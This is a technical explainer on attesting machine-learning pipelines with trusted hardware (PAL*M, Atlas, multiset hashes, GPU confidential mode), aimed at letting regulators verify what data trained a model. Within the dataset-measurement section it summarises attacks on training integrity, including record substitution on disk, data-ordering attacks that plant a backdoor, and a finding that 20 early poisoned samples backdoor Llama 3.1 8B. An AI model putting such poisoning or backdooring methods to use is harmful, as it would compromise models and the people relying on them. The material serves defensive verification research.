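4. The trust domain loads the inputs, hashes them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs.
5. The trust domain puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes in the report field. The processor and the quoting enclave turn the report into a signed quote.
6. The company returns the quote to the initiator, along with the output if it isn't confidential.
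7. The initiator passes both on to the verifiers.

As in Laminator, the trust domain hashes only what has already entered protected memory, so if the company replaces the dataset on disk after step 3, the quote contains the replacement's hash.

The paper describes the report field as the operation, the challenge and the hashes placed end to end. But the four SHA-256 hashes of an evaluation alone take up 128 bytes, and the field holds only 64. An implementation has to store one hash of the whole list instead, as in the earlier example with the nonce and the score.

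Each part of the list prevents a different misreading. The hashes tie the quote to particular files. The operation's name is needed because different operations can involve the same kinds of hash. For example, two dataset hashes might mean that one dataset was made from the other. The challenge shows which request the quote answers.

The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurements of the trust domain's image, the TDX module and the GPU with reference values. If it has the output, it hashes the output and compares the result with the attested hash. Finally, it checks the input hashes with someone who can identify the files, such as the licensor. Any number of verifiers can do this from the same quote without contacting the company.

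According to the paper, the reference values for the environment come from Intel and NVIDIA. Intel can vouch for the TDX module and NVIDIA for the GPU's firmware, but neither has any reason to know the correct hash of an image containing PAL\*M's scripts. Someone has to review that image, a role similar to the endorser's in Laminator.

### Timestamps instead of nonces

A nonce shows that a quote is fresh only to the party that chose the nonce. If the auditing firm picks a random number and the regulator later finds it in a quote, the regulator can't tell whether the firm picked it before the run or copied it from an old quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the nonce from a timestamp, which later readers can interpret even if they weren't present.

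Freshness is also less important for most of these operations. A quote showing that training on one file produced another is still true a year later, and a company gains nothing by presenting it again. The date matters mostly for assessing the environment, for instance if Intel later finds a flaw in processors at a certain patch level.

The timestamp arrives with the request, so an initiator who works with the company can send any date, and the trust domain will include it. Publishing the quote in a public log would at least prove that the quote existed by the day of publication.

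Chantasantitam and colleagues make an exception for inference, where a company could query its model many times and present the answer it likes best. They suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire, so that a prover has only a short time to use each one. They add that a verifier could require session attestations, which also show the earlier exchanges. Neither measure rules out selective reporting, since a company can start several sessions before a nonce expires.

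### A chain from the licensed data to an answer

*ML Property Attestation using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) lists what a client of a machine learning service might want proved: which model produced an answer, how accurate that model is, how it was trained, on what data, and how representative the data were. No single PAL\*M attestation covers all of these properties, so the verifier has to combine several, linking one to another by a hash that appears in both, as with Laminator.

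Suppose the company in the running example downloads a base model, preprocesses the licensed dataset, fine-tunes the model on it, quantises the result, tests it and puts it into service. With lower-case letters for hashes, the evidence is:

- licensor's certificate: d is the licensed dataset
- preprocessing: d became p
- binding: p and p\* are the ordinary hash and the multiset hash of one dataset
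- fine-tuning: base model b, tokenizer k, settings s and data p\* gave model m
- quantisation: model m, tokenizer k and settings s′ gave model n
- evaluation: model n with tokenizer k scored 71% on test set t
- session inference: model n with tokenizer k gave response r to query q after history H

The publisher of the base model has to confirm b, and the publisher of the test has to confirm t. If the evaluation read the test set from disk, t is a multiset hash and needs its own binding attestation.

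| Joint | Hashes that must match | What the regulator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to raw data | d | The model learned from some dataset, but perhaps not the licensed one |
| Raw data to training data | d and p in preprocessing, p and p\* in binding | The licence covers one file and the training used another, with no known connection |
| Base model to fine-tuned model | b | The starting model, and whatever it had already learned, is unknown |
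| Fine-tuned model to quantised model | m | Nothing connects the tested model to the licensed data |
| Quantised model to score | n and k | The score may belong to another version of the model |
| Score to answer | n and k | A customer can't tell whether the tested model gave the answer |

Asokan calls mismatches between the hashes of raw and preprocessed data "property disconnects", which the preprocessing and binding attestations are meant to bridge.

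The order of steps also matters. If the company runs the test before quantising, the evaluation attestation covers m instead of n. The quantisation attestation still shows that n came from m, but the 71% is m's score, and lower precision can change a model's answers. The regulator would have to ask for a second test, on n.

Adapters can also break the chain of attestations. The paper's fine-tuning tests use LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter and leaves the base model unchanged, but its definitions of evaluation and inference include one model as input and no adapter. If the fine-tuning evidence contains the adapter's hash and the company evaluates a file that merges the adapter with the base model, the two hashes differ. The company then needs an attested merging step or a fine-tuning operation that outputs the merged model.

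A company can produce some missing attestations later. It can rerun the binding if it still has the dataset, and it can repeat the preprocessing if the script produces the same bytes every time. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, because training on GPUs often gives slightly different weights on each run. If nobody attested the original run, a second run will probably produce a model with a different hash, and the company would have to deploy that model instead.

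The first model in the chain may also have no attestation of its training. In the paper's tests, the only model trained from scratch is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The larger ones, such as Llama 3.1 with eight billion, are public models with no attestation of their original training. In the example, b therefore identifies a model file but gives no information about the data used to train it. The regulator can conclude that the company fine-tuned the model on licensed data, but not that the whole model was built on licensed data or that the base model's training data excluded the test questions.

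### What the formal verification covers

Protocols like this one can fail even if every signature is sound, for example when an attacker replays a message where nobody expected it. Chantasantitam and colleagues looked for such failures with Tamarin, a tool that searches every possible order of steps in a protocol. They assumed the attacker controls the network, the disk and the path between the trust domain and the quoting enclave. The attacker can read, drop and alter any data there, but can't forge a signature or reverse a hash.

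They set six goals:

| Goal | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality of secrets | The attacker never learns the keys or any private output |
| Measurement of the trust domain | The image named in an accepted quote was really installed |
| Authenticity of the quote | The quoting enclave signed every accepted quote |
| Integrity of the quote | The quoting enclave checked the processor's MAC before signing |
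| Integrity of the output | The output came from running the named operation on the named inputs |
| Measurement of the inputs | The named inputs were loaded into protected memory |

The paper checks these goals in four cases, covering datasets held in memory or read from disk, each with public or private outputs. Tamarin confirmed them all, taking between 2 and 89 seconds per case. The Tamarin model includes one assumption about datasets on disk, which the paper supports with a proof by hand. The proof shows that an attacker who feeds the trust domain a wrong record without changing the final hash must have found a collision, meaning two different collections with the same multiset hash.

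This is useful evidence about the order of messages, but it covers less than "formally verified" might suggest. Tamarin works on symbols and represents all of training as an abstract function, runOp, so it can't detect a bug in PyTorch or in a measurer that computes the wrong score. The output goal rules out someone replacing the result on its way to the verifier, but it doesn't rule out errors in calculating that result.

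Chantasantitam and colleagues also treat the GPU and the trust domain as a single trusted unit. They assume that the two have already exchanged keys, and they don't model an attacker who assigns a different GPU later. For a large language model, their analysis therefore excludes the device that does most of the arithmetic.

Some of the results follow from how the formal model is built. Its published rules let the verifier accept a quote only together with an internal marker, which the quoting enclave's step creates and the attacker can't tamper with. A real verifier receives only the quote, without a marker, and has to rely on the signature. The signature should give the same protection, but the model doesn't test this as strictly as it could, because its rules never let the verifier accept a forged quote.

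The modelled trust domain also omits random sampling and reads records from the disk in sequence. Two runs with the same multiset hash must therefore have read the records in the same order, and the paper proves that they produce the same model. Actual training shuffles the records, so two runs can have the same multiset hash but read the data in different orders and produce different models. The quote is still accurate because it includes the hash of the resulting model, but the dataset hash alone doesn't determine that model. Fixing the order would require including a random seed in the hashed settings.

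None of the six goals concerns freshness. The paper argues separately that the challenge lets the verifier detect a replayed quote, which is true if the verifier knows which challenge to expect. The goal about the trust domain's image establishes only that the image was installed, so the verifier still needs a reference value to check that it was the right one.

### Atlas and the order of the pipeline

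*Atlas*, by three researchers at Intel Labs, treats the same problem as a supply-chain problem. It focuses mainly on contractors or hosting services that tamper with a model between stages. For example, a cloud provider paid to train a company's model might skip a step to save money.

Atlas runs a client program alongside each stage of the pipeline. The client hashes every input and output file and records what the stage did, while the pipeline code runs inside a TEE such as Intel TDX. When the stage ends, the client signs the record with a key generated in the TEE. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain from the finished model back to the data. Atlas stores the records in an append-only log, together with the hashes that the producers expect their files to have.

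A verifier checks who signed a record and whether the files match the expected hashes. It then checks whether the recorded system and steps match what it expected, and follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. These checks reveal whether someone skipped a stage, ran it in the wrong order or handed it to an unauthorised operator. The prototype fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, the prototype added less than 8% to training time.

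According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Atlas proves that files followed the expected steps, whereas PAL\*M proves that an output has a stated relation to its inputs. In the example, Atlas would show that the evaluation stage ran on model n after quantisation, and PAL\*M would show that the evaluation function returned 71% for n on test set t.

This difference is smaller than it sounds, because both systems sign the identity of some code along with hashes of its inputs and outputs. If an Atlas evaluation stage writes its score to a file, a regulator who has reviewed that stage's code could draw the same conclusion about the 71%. But Atlas doesn't define which conclusion to draw, and it lists property attestation as future work.

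The technical differences matter more for language models. Atlas leaves GPU attestation to later hardware. It also hashes whole files, and Chantasantitam and colleagues object that someone could change a dataset on disk after it is hashed but before training reads a record. PAL\*M hashes each record as the training program reads it.

Atlas keeps related evidence together better than PAL\*M does. A PAL\*M quote doesn't refer to any other quote, so a regulator who receives several has to work out how they fit together, and may not know that another exists. An Atlas record identifies the records it builds on, and the log keeps a copy that the company can't withdraw unnoticed. This works only if the log operator is honest, as Atlas assumes, and the company logged the run.

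The two designs can work together. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that an initiator could publish PAL\*M's quotes in a transparency log. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* proposes that PAL\*M attest the properties of models and datasets and that Atlas record the evidence as part of their history.

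## Measuring a dataset too large for protected memory

In the running example, the fine-tuning evidence identifies the training data by a multiset hash, p\*. PAL\*M needs this second kind of hash because a large dataset never enters the trust domain all at once. The Pile, a public text collection for training language models, is more than 800 GB, while the trust domain in PAL\*M's prototype has 128 GB of memory.

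A dataset that fits in protected memory is easy to measure because the program can copy in the whole file and hash it once, as Laminator does.

### Checking a file and then using it

For larger datasets, training libraries such as Hugging Face's use memory mapping. The operating system gives the file a range of memory addresses but leaves its contents on disk. When the program reads an address in that range, the operating system fetches the matching piece of the file, which it can discard when memory runs short. Training software usually picks records at random, because a fixed order can bias the model.

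Because the host controls the disk, it can overwrite a record after the program hashes the dataset but before the program fetches that record for training. The quote then contains the licensed dataset's hash, even though the model learned from the altered record. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. Hashing the file again after training doesn't help, because the host can restore the original record first.

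PAL\*M therefore measures each record when the training program fetches it. The program has to copy the record into its own memory, hash the copy and train on that same copy. If it hashed the record in the mapped file and then read it from there again for training, the operating system might have discarded the record in between, and the host could return different data the second time.

### A hash that ignores order

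The program now has a separate hash for every record and must combine them into one value. A simple method is a hash chain:

c_i = h(c_(i−1) ‖ d_i)

where d_i is the i-th record to arrive. TDX fills its RTMR registers this way because the order of start-up events matters. With random sampling, the order is different on every run. Three records can arrive in six orders, each with its own final value, and the number of orders for 52,000 records is astronomical. The licensor couldn't publish one reference value in advance, and the regulator would need the exact order of that particular run to recompute the chain.

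What's needed is an operation that gives the same result in any order, such as multiplication. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, introduced several hashes of this kind. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies of each item does. PAL\*M uses their multiplicative version:

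MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here M is the multiset, M_b is the number of times record b occurs in it, and h hashes a record to an element of a finite field. For a prime q, the field consists of the integers from 0 to q − 1, and the program keeps only the remainder on division by q after each multiplication. The program starts with 1 and multiplies by each record's hash as the record arrives, so it doesn't have to store the collection.

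If q = 101 and three records have hashes 7, 20 and 33, the program multiplies the first two hashes to get 140, which is 39 modulo 101. It then multiplies 39 by 33 to get 1287, which is 75 modulo 101. If the records arrive in the order 33, 7, 20, the running values are 33, 29 and again 75. If the host replaces the record whose hash is 20 with one whose hash is 21, the result is 3.

A field this small is insecure. It allows only 100 nonzero results, so about one substitute dataset in a hundred matches by chance. An attacker can also construct a match deliberately. For example, records with hashes 7, 2 and 27 also give 75, and finding a text with any given hash takes only about a hundred attempts.

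In a large field, the security depends on the discrete logarithm assumption. Let g be a generator, an element whose powers include every nonzero element of the field. The assumption is that, given g and a random y, nobody can feasibly find the x for which g^x = y. Clarke and colleagues prove that anyone who could find two different multisets with the same hash could also compute discrete logarithms. Roughly, two such multisets give a product of record hashes and their inverses that equals 1. The proof builds each record hash from powers of g and y with known exponents, so the product becomes an equation in which x is the only unknown. The proof treats h as a perfectly random function.

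PAL\*M uses a 2048-bit prime. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha, 2016) cites an estimate of about 3200 bits for 128-bit security, the level at which an attack takes around 2^128 steps, so PAL\*M's margin is somewhat smaller. The proof also requires the record hashes produced by h to be spread over the whole field, but the prototype uses SHA-256, which produces only 256 bits. An implementation has to stretch that output to the length of the prime before multiplying, and the PAL\*M paper doesn't describe this step.

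A faster operation such as XOR, which adds bits without carrying, would be insecure. With a public h and 256-bit hashes, an attacker with a few hundred records can solve a system of linear equations to find a subset that gives any desired result. Clarke and colleagues' XOR version prevents this with a secret key, but the licensor couldn't compute a reference value without that key.

### Hashing each record with its index

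A product of record hashes does not depend on the order of the records, so the host can rearrange the training data without changing the product. For example, the host can return record 2 when the program asks for record 1, and later return record 1 when the program asks for record 2.

Chantasantitam and colleagues close this gap by hashing d_i ‖ i, the record followed by its position in the dataset. The program uses the position it requested, not one supplied by the host. If the host swaps records 1 and 2, the program multiplies in the hashes of record 2 at position 1 and record 1 at position 2, neither of which is part of the reference value.

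| What the host does | Hash of records alone | Hash of records with indices |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a record with another text | Changes | Changes |
| Returns record 1 twice and never record 2 | Changes | Changes |
| Swaps records 1 and 2 | Stays the same | Changes |

The index needs a fixed length. Suppose record 2 is "x1", record 12 is "y", and the program appends the index as ordinary digits. It then hashes "x12" and "y12". If the host instead returns "y1" for record 2 and "x" for record 12, the program hashes the same two strings. The security proof in the PAL\*M paper treats the record and its index as a pair, so it assumes an encoding without this ambiguity.

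Clarke and colleagues had used multiset hashes in much the same way to check a processor's external memory. Their checker keeps one hash of everything it writes and another of everything it reads. Each item consists of an address, a value and a time stamp. At the end, the checker reads every address once more and compares the two hashes. The time stamps stop the memory from returning old values. A training set needs no time stamps because nobody should write to it, and the index replaces the address.

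### What the order of the records can do

Index binding doesn't fix the order in which the program requests the records, since the same pairs give the same product in any order. The proof for datasets on disk lets the attacker choose the order and guarantees only the contents.

Order can affect the model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, approximate the weights after one epoch, a single pass through the data, in N batches:

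θ_(N+1) ≈ θ_1 − η Σ_j ∇L_j(θ_1) + η² Σ_j Σ_(k<j) ∇∇L_j(θ_1) ∇L_k(θ_1)

where θ_1 is the starting weights, η is the learning rate and L_j is the model's error on batch j. The first sum is the same in any order. The second combines each batch with the batches before it, so it changes with the order.

The attacker trains a small substitute model on the same data during the first epoch, ranks the records by that model's error, and then feeds them to the real model in a harmful order, such as easiest first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, sorting individual records lowered the best test accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. Those best scores came from the first epoch, before the sorting began, and accuracy in later epochs was close to random guessing. Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy by only 11 to 12 percentage points. For a small classifier of news articles, sorting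 records lowered accuracy by between 2 and 34 points, while rearranging batches made almost no difference.

Another version of the attack picks genuine records whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of a poisoned batch. An attacker with access to the model could use this method to plant a backdoor. When the input contained a chosen trigger, the model gave the attacker's answer 91% of the time, compared with 99% when the backdoor was planted with actual poisoned data.

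A more recent attempt had a much weaker effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose the first 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to disable parts of a small network. Accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93% to 95.04%. Some of that difference may be chance, because each condition was run only once.

A regulator may be more concerned about effects that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) shows that the data used in the most recent updates can shift accuracy between women and men within a single epoch, while overall accuracy changes little. Order also matters when a dataset already contains poisoned records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that, when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, 20 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor if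 they came at the beginning of training but not at the end.

PAL\*M blocks most of the routes that Shumailov and colleagues describe, who suggest that an attacker could hide in the disk, the operating system or the sampling software. Index binding protects against attacks from the disk, and the operating system and sampling software are part of the trust domain's measured image. The company would have to run different code to reorder records according to the model's errors. It can still train several times with different shuffle seeds and keep the model it likes best. If the settings let it turn off shuffling, it can also sort the file beforehand.

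Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose deriving the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_n) ‖ r)

A public random generator turns the seed s into the training order, for one epoch or several. Changing a single bit of one record gives a completely different order, so the company can't design records to suit their places in the sequence. The 32-bit number r lets the company run more than one experiment. It also lets the company choose among about four billion orders, although it would have to do some training to learn the effect of any of them. Choi and colleagues designed this method for verification without trusted hardware, but a trust domain could compute the same seed if it made an extra pass through the data before training.

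Another option is to record the order in which training uses the records. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a hash tree that includes the indices of the records used at each step, so a verifier can check the order afterwards.

### Records read twice or not at all

Chantasantitam and colleagues say their method applies only when the program reads every record exactly once. They consider this normal for language models, but common training settings don't meet this condition.

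If training runs for k epochs, the program reads the whole dataset k times, so every exponent is k times as large and the result is MSH(D)^k. Two epochs in the toy example give 75² = 5625, which leaves a remainder of 70. A regulator who knows k can raise the reference value to the same power. Alternatively, the program can start a new product for each epoch and compare it with the previous epoch's product, which would also reveal tampering before the run ends.

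Software may read records more than once without the user noticing. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 test questions, the PAL\*M experiments measured about 28,100 records. The evaluation software probably read each question twice. If so, the regulator would have to compare the result with the square of the reference value.

Sampling with replacement is harder because the program draws each record from the full dataset and can pick the same one again. After as many draws as there are records, about 37% of a large dataset has never appeared, and some other records have appeared several times. In the toy example, drawing the hashes 7, 7 and 33 gives 1617, which leaves a remainder of 1, the same value as for an empty collection. In a secure field this coincidence wouldn't happen, but the result still wouldn't match the reference value, and the regulator couldn't tell an unlucky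 draw from tampering. The program would have to report how often it used each record, and someone with the data would have to recompute the product.

Similar mismatches arise when training drops the last incomplete batch, stops after a fixed number of steps or sets aside 5% of the records for validation. If the program chooses the subset in advance, an attested preprocessing step can write it out as a dataset with its own multiset hash.

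Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for other partial reads. To build it, a program hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. To check one record, the program hashes it, hashes the result together with the neighbouring hash at each level, and compares the final value with the root. The work of checking a record grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so the 74 million records of BookCorpus, the largest dataset in the PAL\*M tests, need 27 levels.

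A Merkle tree shows that each record is genuine before the program uses it, no matter how often or in what order the program reads the records. It doesn't show which records the program read, so a regulator who wants to know that an evaluation included every question has to rely on a review of the code. A multiset hash checks the whole collection of reads, but it reveals a mismatch only at the end, after the program has already processed the false record. This is dangerous if a malformed record can exploit a bug in the software that reads it.

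Late detection is usually acceptable for training, because the company has nothing to show a verifier until the run produces a quote. *Towards Constant Bandwidth Overhead Integrity Checking of Untrusted Data* (Clarke, Suh and colleagues, 2005) combines hash trees with a log-based check to make use of the same pattern in programs that perform many data operations before they export a result.

### Binding a multiset hash to a file hash

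The binding attestation links the multiset hash to the licensor's ordinary file hash. Its definition requires only that both hashes come from the same dataset, so a reviewer has to check how the program reads the file. If the program read the file separately for each hash, the host could supply the licensed dataset the first time and a different one the second time. The signed pair would then link the licensed file to the wrong multiset hash. To prevent this, the program should load the file into protected memory one piece at a time, feed each piece to the ordinary hash, and split the same bytes into records for the multiset hash before loading the next piece.

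The multiset hash also depends on how the program splits the file into records. It covers only the records and their positions, while an ordinary hash covers every byte of the file, including headers and formatting, so the same texts in two file formats have different file hashes but can have the same multiset hash. If faulty file-reading code skips some of the text, the binding still links the hash of the complete file to a multiset hash of only the text that was read.

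One binding works for every later run on the same dataset. The licensor can compute the multiset hash without a secret key, so it can publish the hash and make the binding unnecessary, as long as both sides agree on how to divide the file into records. For operations that read only part of a dataset, a binding can link the multiset hash to a Merkle root in the same way.

### Elliptic-curve versions

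The multiset hash accounts for most of the overhead of PAL\*M's dataset measurements. A multiset hash based on an elliptic curve would be smaller and might be faster. Points on such a curve can be added in any order with the same result, so the program can turn each record into a point and add up the points. Known methods for computing discrete logarithms are much less effective on a well-chosen curve, so a hash of about 256 bits can replace one of 3200.

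Maitin-Shepard and colleagues processed more than three million items per second on one 4 GHz processor with an elliptic-curve hash. Their comparisons imply that it is roughly seven times as fast as the multiplicative hash at the same security level. When Chantasantitam and colleagues computed an attribute distribution, a simpler elliptic-curve hash reduced measurement time by 47.41%. They see this as evidence that the arithmetic takes most of the time. But their Python prototype spends over two milliseconds on each record with the multiplicative hash, about a thousand times as long as Maitin-Shepard and colleagues' figures imply for that method. Most of that time is therefore probably due to the implementation.

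The difficult part is turning a record into a point. On the curve y² = x³ + ax + b, only about half the possible values of x belong to a point. The simple method, try-and-increment, takes x from the record's hash and adds 1 until it finds a value that works. The number of attempts varies between records, so a host that can time the operation learns something about the record. If the host suspects that a text is in a private dataset, it can work out how many attempts the text needs and look for the matching delay. One delay reveals very little, but the delays over thousands of records could confirm a guess about the whole dataset.

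Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore consider the simple method suitable only for public datasets. *Hashing to Elliptic Curves* (Faz-Hernandez, Scott and colleagues, 2023) advises against it altogether because it has repeatedly caused timing leaks. The paper specifies methods that can run in constant time, including for P-256, the curve used in the PAL\*M test. A private dataset needs one of these methods or the deterministic method of Maitin-Shepard and colleagues.

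### Checking the disk instead of the records

dm-verity, the standard Linux tool for verifying a read-only disk, can protect the trust domain's own software and also works for datasets. It uses a hash tree built beforehand over the disk's fixed-size blocks. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the read fails if the block can't be verified up to the root hash.

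The training script needs no changes, and repeated epochs, partial reads and sampling with replacement all work. The kernel checks a block every time it loads the block into protected memory, so the host cannot substitute another version. The trust domain must include the root hash in its evidence, either among the measured boot parameters or in the report field.

The logarithmic overhead of a hash tree is also small in practice. With blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes of 32 bytes, each block of the tree holds 128 hashes. A tree over 800 GB of data then has four levels and takes up about 6 GB, which fits in the prototype's memory. Once the kernel has verified and cached the tree, reading another block of data requires computing only one hash.

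But the root hash covers a whole disk image, including the file system and the placement of files, so it doesn't match the licensor's hash of the dataset. The licensor would have to distribute the image or publish its root hash, or the company would need another way to link the two hashes. A related tool, fs-verity, builds the hash tree over a single file, which is closer to what a licensor would publish. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page lists the block size and an optional salt, a value added before hashing, as settings. Both affect the hash, so the licensor and the company would have to agree on them.

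Chantasantitam and colleagues don't compare PAL\*M with dm-verity. If the dataset is fixed and the licensor is willing to publish its root hash, dm-verity looks simpler and supports more ways of reading the data. A multiset hash is more useful when nobody has built a hash tree in advance or when the files may be stored in different layouts. It also lets several machines measure separate parts of one dataset and multiply the results.

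## Extending protection to GPUs and to many machines

A multiset hash covers the records that enter the trust domain, but the arithmetic that turns them into a model happens on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that a GPU, unlike a disk or a network card, needs data in clear text because it has to compute with them. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) can encrypt a file before handing it to a disk, which only has to store it. With an ordinary GPU, a hostile host can change the records or the weights without affecting the TDX quote, either as they cross PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU, or once they are in the GPU's memory.

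Keeping everything on the CPU is too slow. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, found that an unprotected GPU runs a neural network at least 50 times as fast as an SGX enclave. Enclaves had very little memory then, so the gap would be different today. But *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full training inside a CPU's TEE as often impractical.

### Checking the work of an untrusted GPU

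Slalom lets the enclave send its heaviest arithmetic to an ordinary GPU and check the answers. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the enclave picks a random vector s and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs)

Freivalds published this method in 1977. It takes 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, whereas ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check therefore needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

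For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the GPU returns 51 in place of 50. With s = (1, 2), the left side of the test is (63, 145) and the right side is (63, 143), so the enclave rejects the product. With s = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the enclave accepts the wrong product. The GPU therefore must not be able to predict s, and the entries of s should come from a large set. Slalom draws them from about a million values and runs the test twice per layer. For a network with 50 layers, a cheating GPU has less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong result accepted.

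The enclave computes the remaining steps itself. These steps make up about 1.5% of the work in VGG16, an image classifier. Slalom ran several image classifiers roughly 4 to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone.

Slalom can hide a user's input from the GPU by adding random numbers to it, but it can't hide the weights. That is a serious gap for a customer who rents a GPU in the cloud. The gap doesn't matter to the regulator in the running example, because the company that owns the GPU also owns the weights, and the regulator needs only the correctness check.

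Training is harder to check than inference. The test needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom rounds all values to integers, but Tramèr and Boneh note that the weights change too much in size during training for their simple rounding scheme. Slalom also saves time by computing part of each test in advance, which relies on fixed weights, and training changes the weights after every batch. Tramèr and Boneh left the problem open. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* avoids it by having the CPU's TEE keep the model and the random noise, let an older GPU compute the updates, and recompute a random sample of them.

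### Confidential mode on the H100

NVIDIA took a different approach and built the protection into the GPU, starting with the H100. In confidential mode, the GPU works for a CVM on an Intel or AMD processor, and existing GPU programs run without changes. Gu and colleagues pieced together how this works from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments:

1. The host's administrator sets a flag in a memory chip attached to the GPU. The new mode takes effect when the GPU next resets.
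2. Several small processors on the GPU start one after another. Each loads its firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it.
3. The GPU derives an attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and from hashes of its firmware. It certifies this key with its device identity key, which is unique to the chip and which NVIDIA burned in at the factory.
4. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM and the GPU agree on a shared secret through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol for authenticating devices. From this secret they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
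5. A firewall on the GPU closes most of its control registers, and the protected part of its memory, to the host.
6. A verifier program in the CVM checks the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
7. The verifier requests an attestation report. The GPU signs 64 records of its firmware and configuration, together with a nonce that the CVM chose, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.
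8. The verifier compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. If they match, the CVM can declare the GPU ready for use.

From then on, data travel through a staging buffer, an area of main memory that both the CVM and the GPU can access and that the CVM's encryption doesn't cover. To send training records, the CVM encrypts them with one of the shared keys and puts them in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into protected GPU memory. Results return to the CVM the same way. Both sides keep a counter that changes with every message, so the host can't replay an old message.

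PAL\*M uses the GPU's signed attestation report as its GPU token. Chantasantitam and colleagues use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service to verify the report, whereas Gu and colleagues describe a verifier inside the CVM. With the service, the regulator doesn't have to trust a verifier on the company's machine, but NVIDIA then makes the GPU, supplies the reference values and decides whether the report matches them.

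### What encryption covers and what it doesn't

The GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory while it computes. It relies on the firewall to refuse requests from outside, and on the physical difficulty of reaching memory in the same package as the chip.

| Where the data are | Encrypted | Protection against the host |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM's main memory | Yes | Encryption and access control |
| Staging buffer and PCIe, contents of messages | Yes | Encryption and integrity checks |
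| Staging buffer, some headers, pointers and completion signals | No | Little or none |
| Protected GPU memory | No | Access control |
| NVLink between H100s in multi-GPU mode | No | None against someone who taps the link |

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly four million register addresses visible to the host. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of these registers do. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why they have to stay readable.

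They also followed six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU. Bulk data were generally well protected, but the driver's commands to the GPU were only partly protected. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in clear text, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host can change those pointers, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The signals to the driver that the GPU has finished wiping memory are also unprotected.

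Most of these weaknesses reveal information about the work that the company in the running example already knows. The pointers are a greater concern for the regulator, because a command could be skipped or repeated without the error appearing in the evidence. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

The main components of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that launches the computations, are closed. Researchers could see which keys CUDA fetched, but had to infer how it protects the programs, their arguments and the commands that start them. The GPU's firmware is also closed. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents attribute attestation to different small processors on the chip, and outsiders can't tell which account is right for a given GPU. As with other closed components, a matching reference value shows only that the GPU runs the firmware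 NVIDIA released.

### Two valid signatures, two different machines

A company with two GPUs could send the regulator a valid TDX quote and a valid GPU token without training on the GPU that produced the token. It could train on an ordinary GPU that it has tampered with and get the token from an H100 in the next rack.

A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the company can pass the nonce to the H100 and receive a fresh token. This is a relay attack, like the one on quotes described earlier. *PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays between two TEEs on processors by having both derive a key that depends on the machine. One TEE encrypts the nonce with its key and the other decrypts it. If somebody has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails. A GPU can't derive the processor's key, so the GPU and the processor have to create a shared key.

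PAL\*M uses the SPDM session for this purpose. The trust domain includes the GPU's token in its evidence, and Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that the session keys tie all later traffic to the GPU that the token describes. For the regulator, the argument has four steps:

- The quote shows that the trust domain loaded the reviewed image, which includes NVIDIA's driver.
- The driver opens a session only with a device that proves its identity.
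- The token comes from the device at the other end of that session.
- Only that device can decrypt the commands and data, and return results that pass the integrity check.

The quote supports the first step directly, but the other three depend on the code in the image. If a script accepted the token as a file from the host, every signature would still be valid, and the token could describe any H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that the quote also covers session setup, but the report field in their protocol contains only the operation, the challenge and the measurements. Adding a hash of the session's handshake would let the regulator check the link while relying less on the review of the image.

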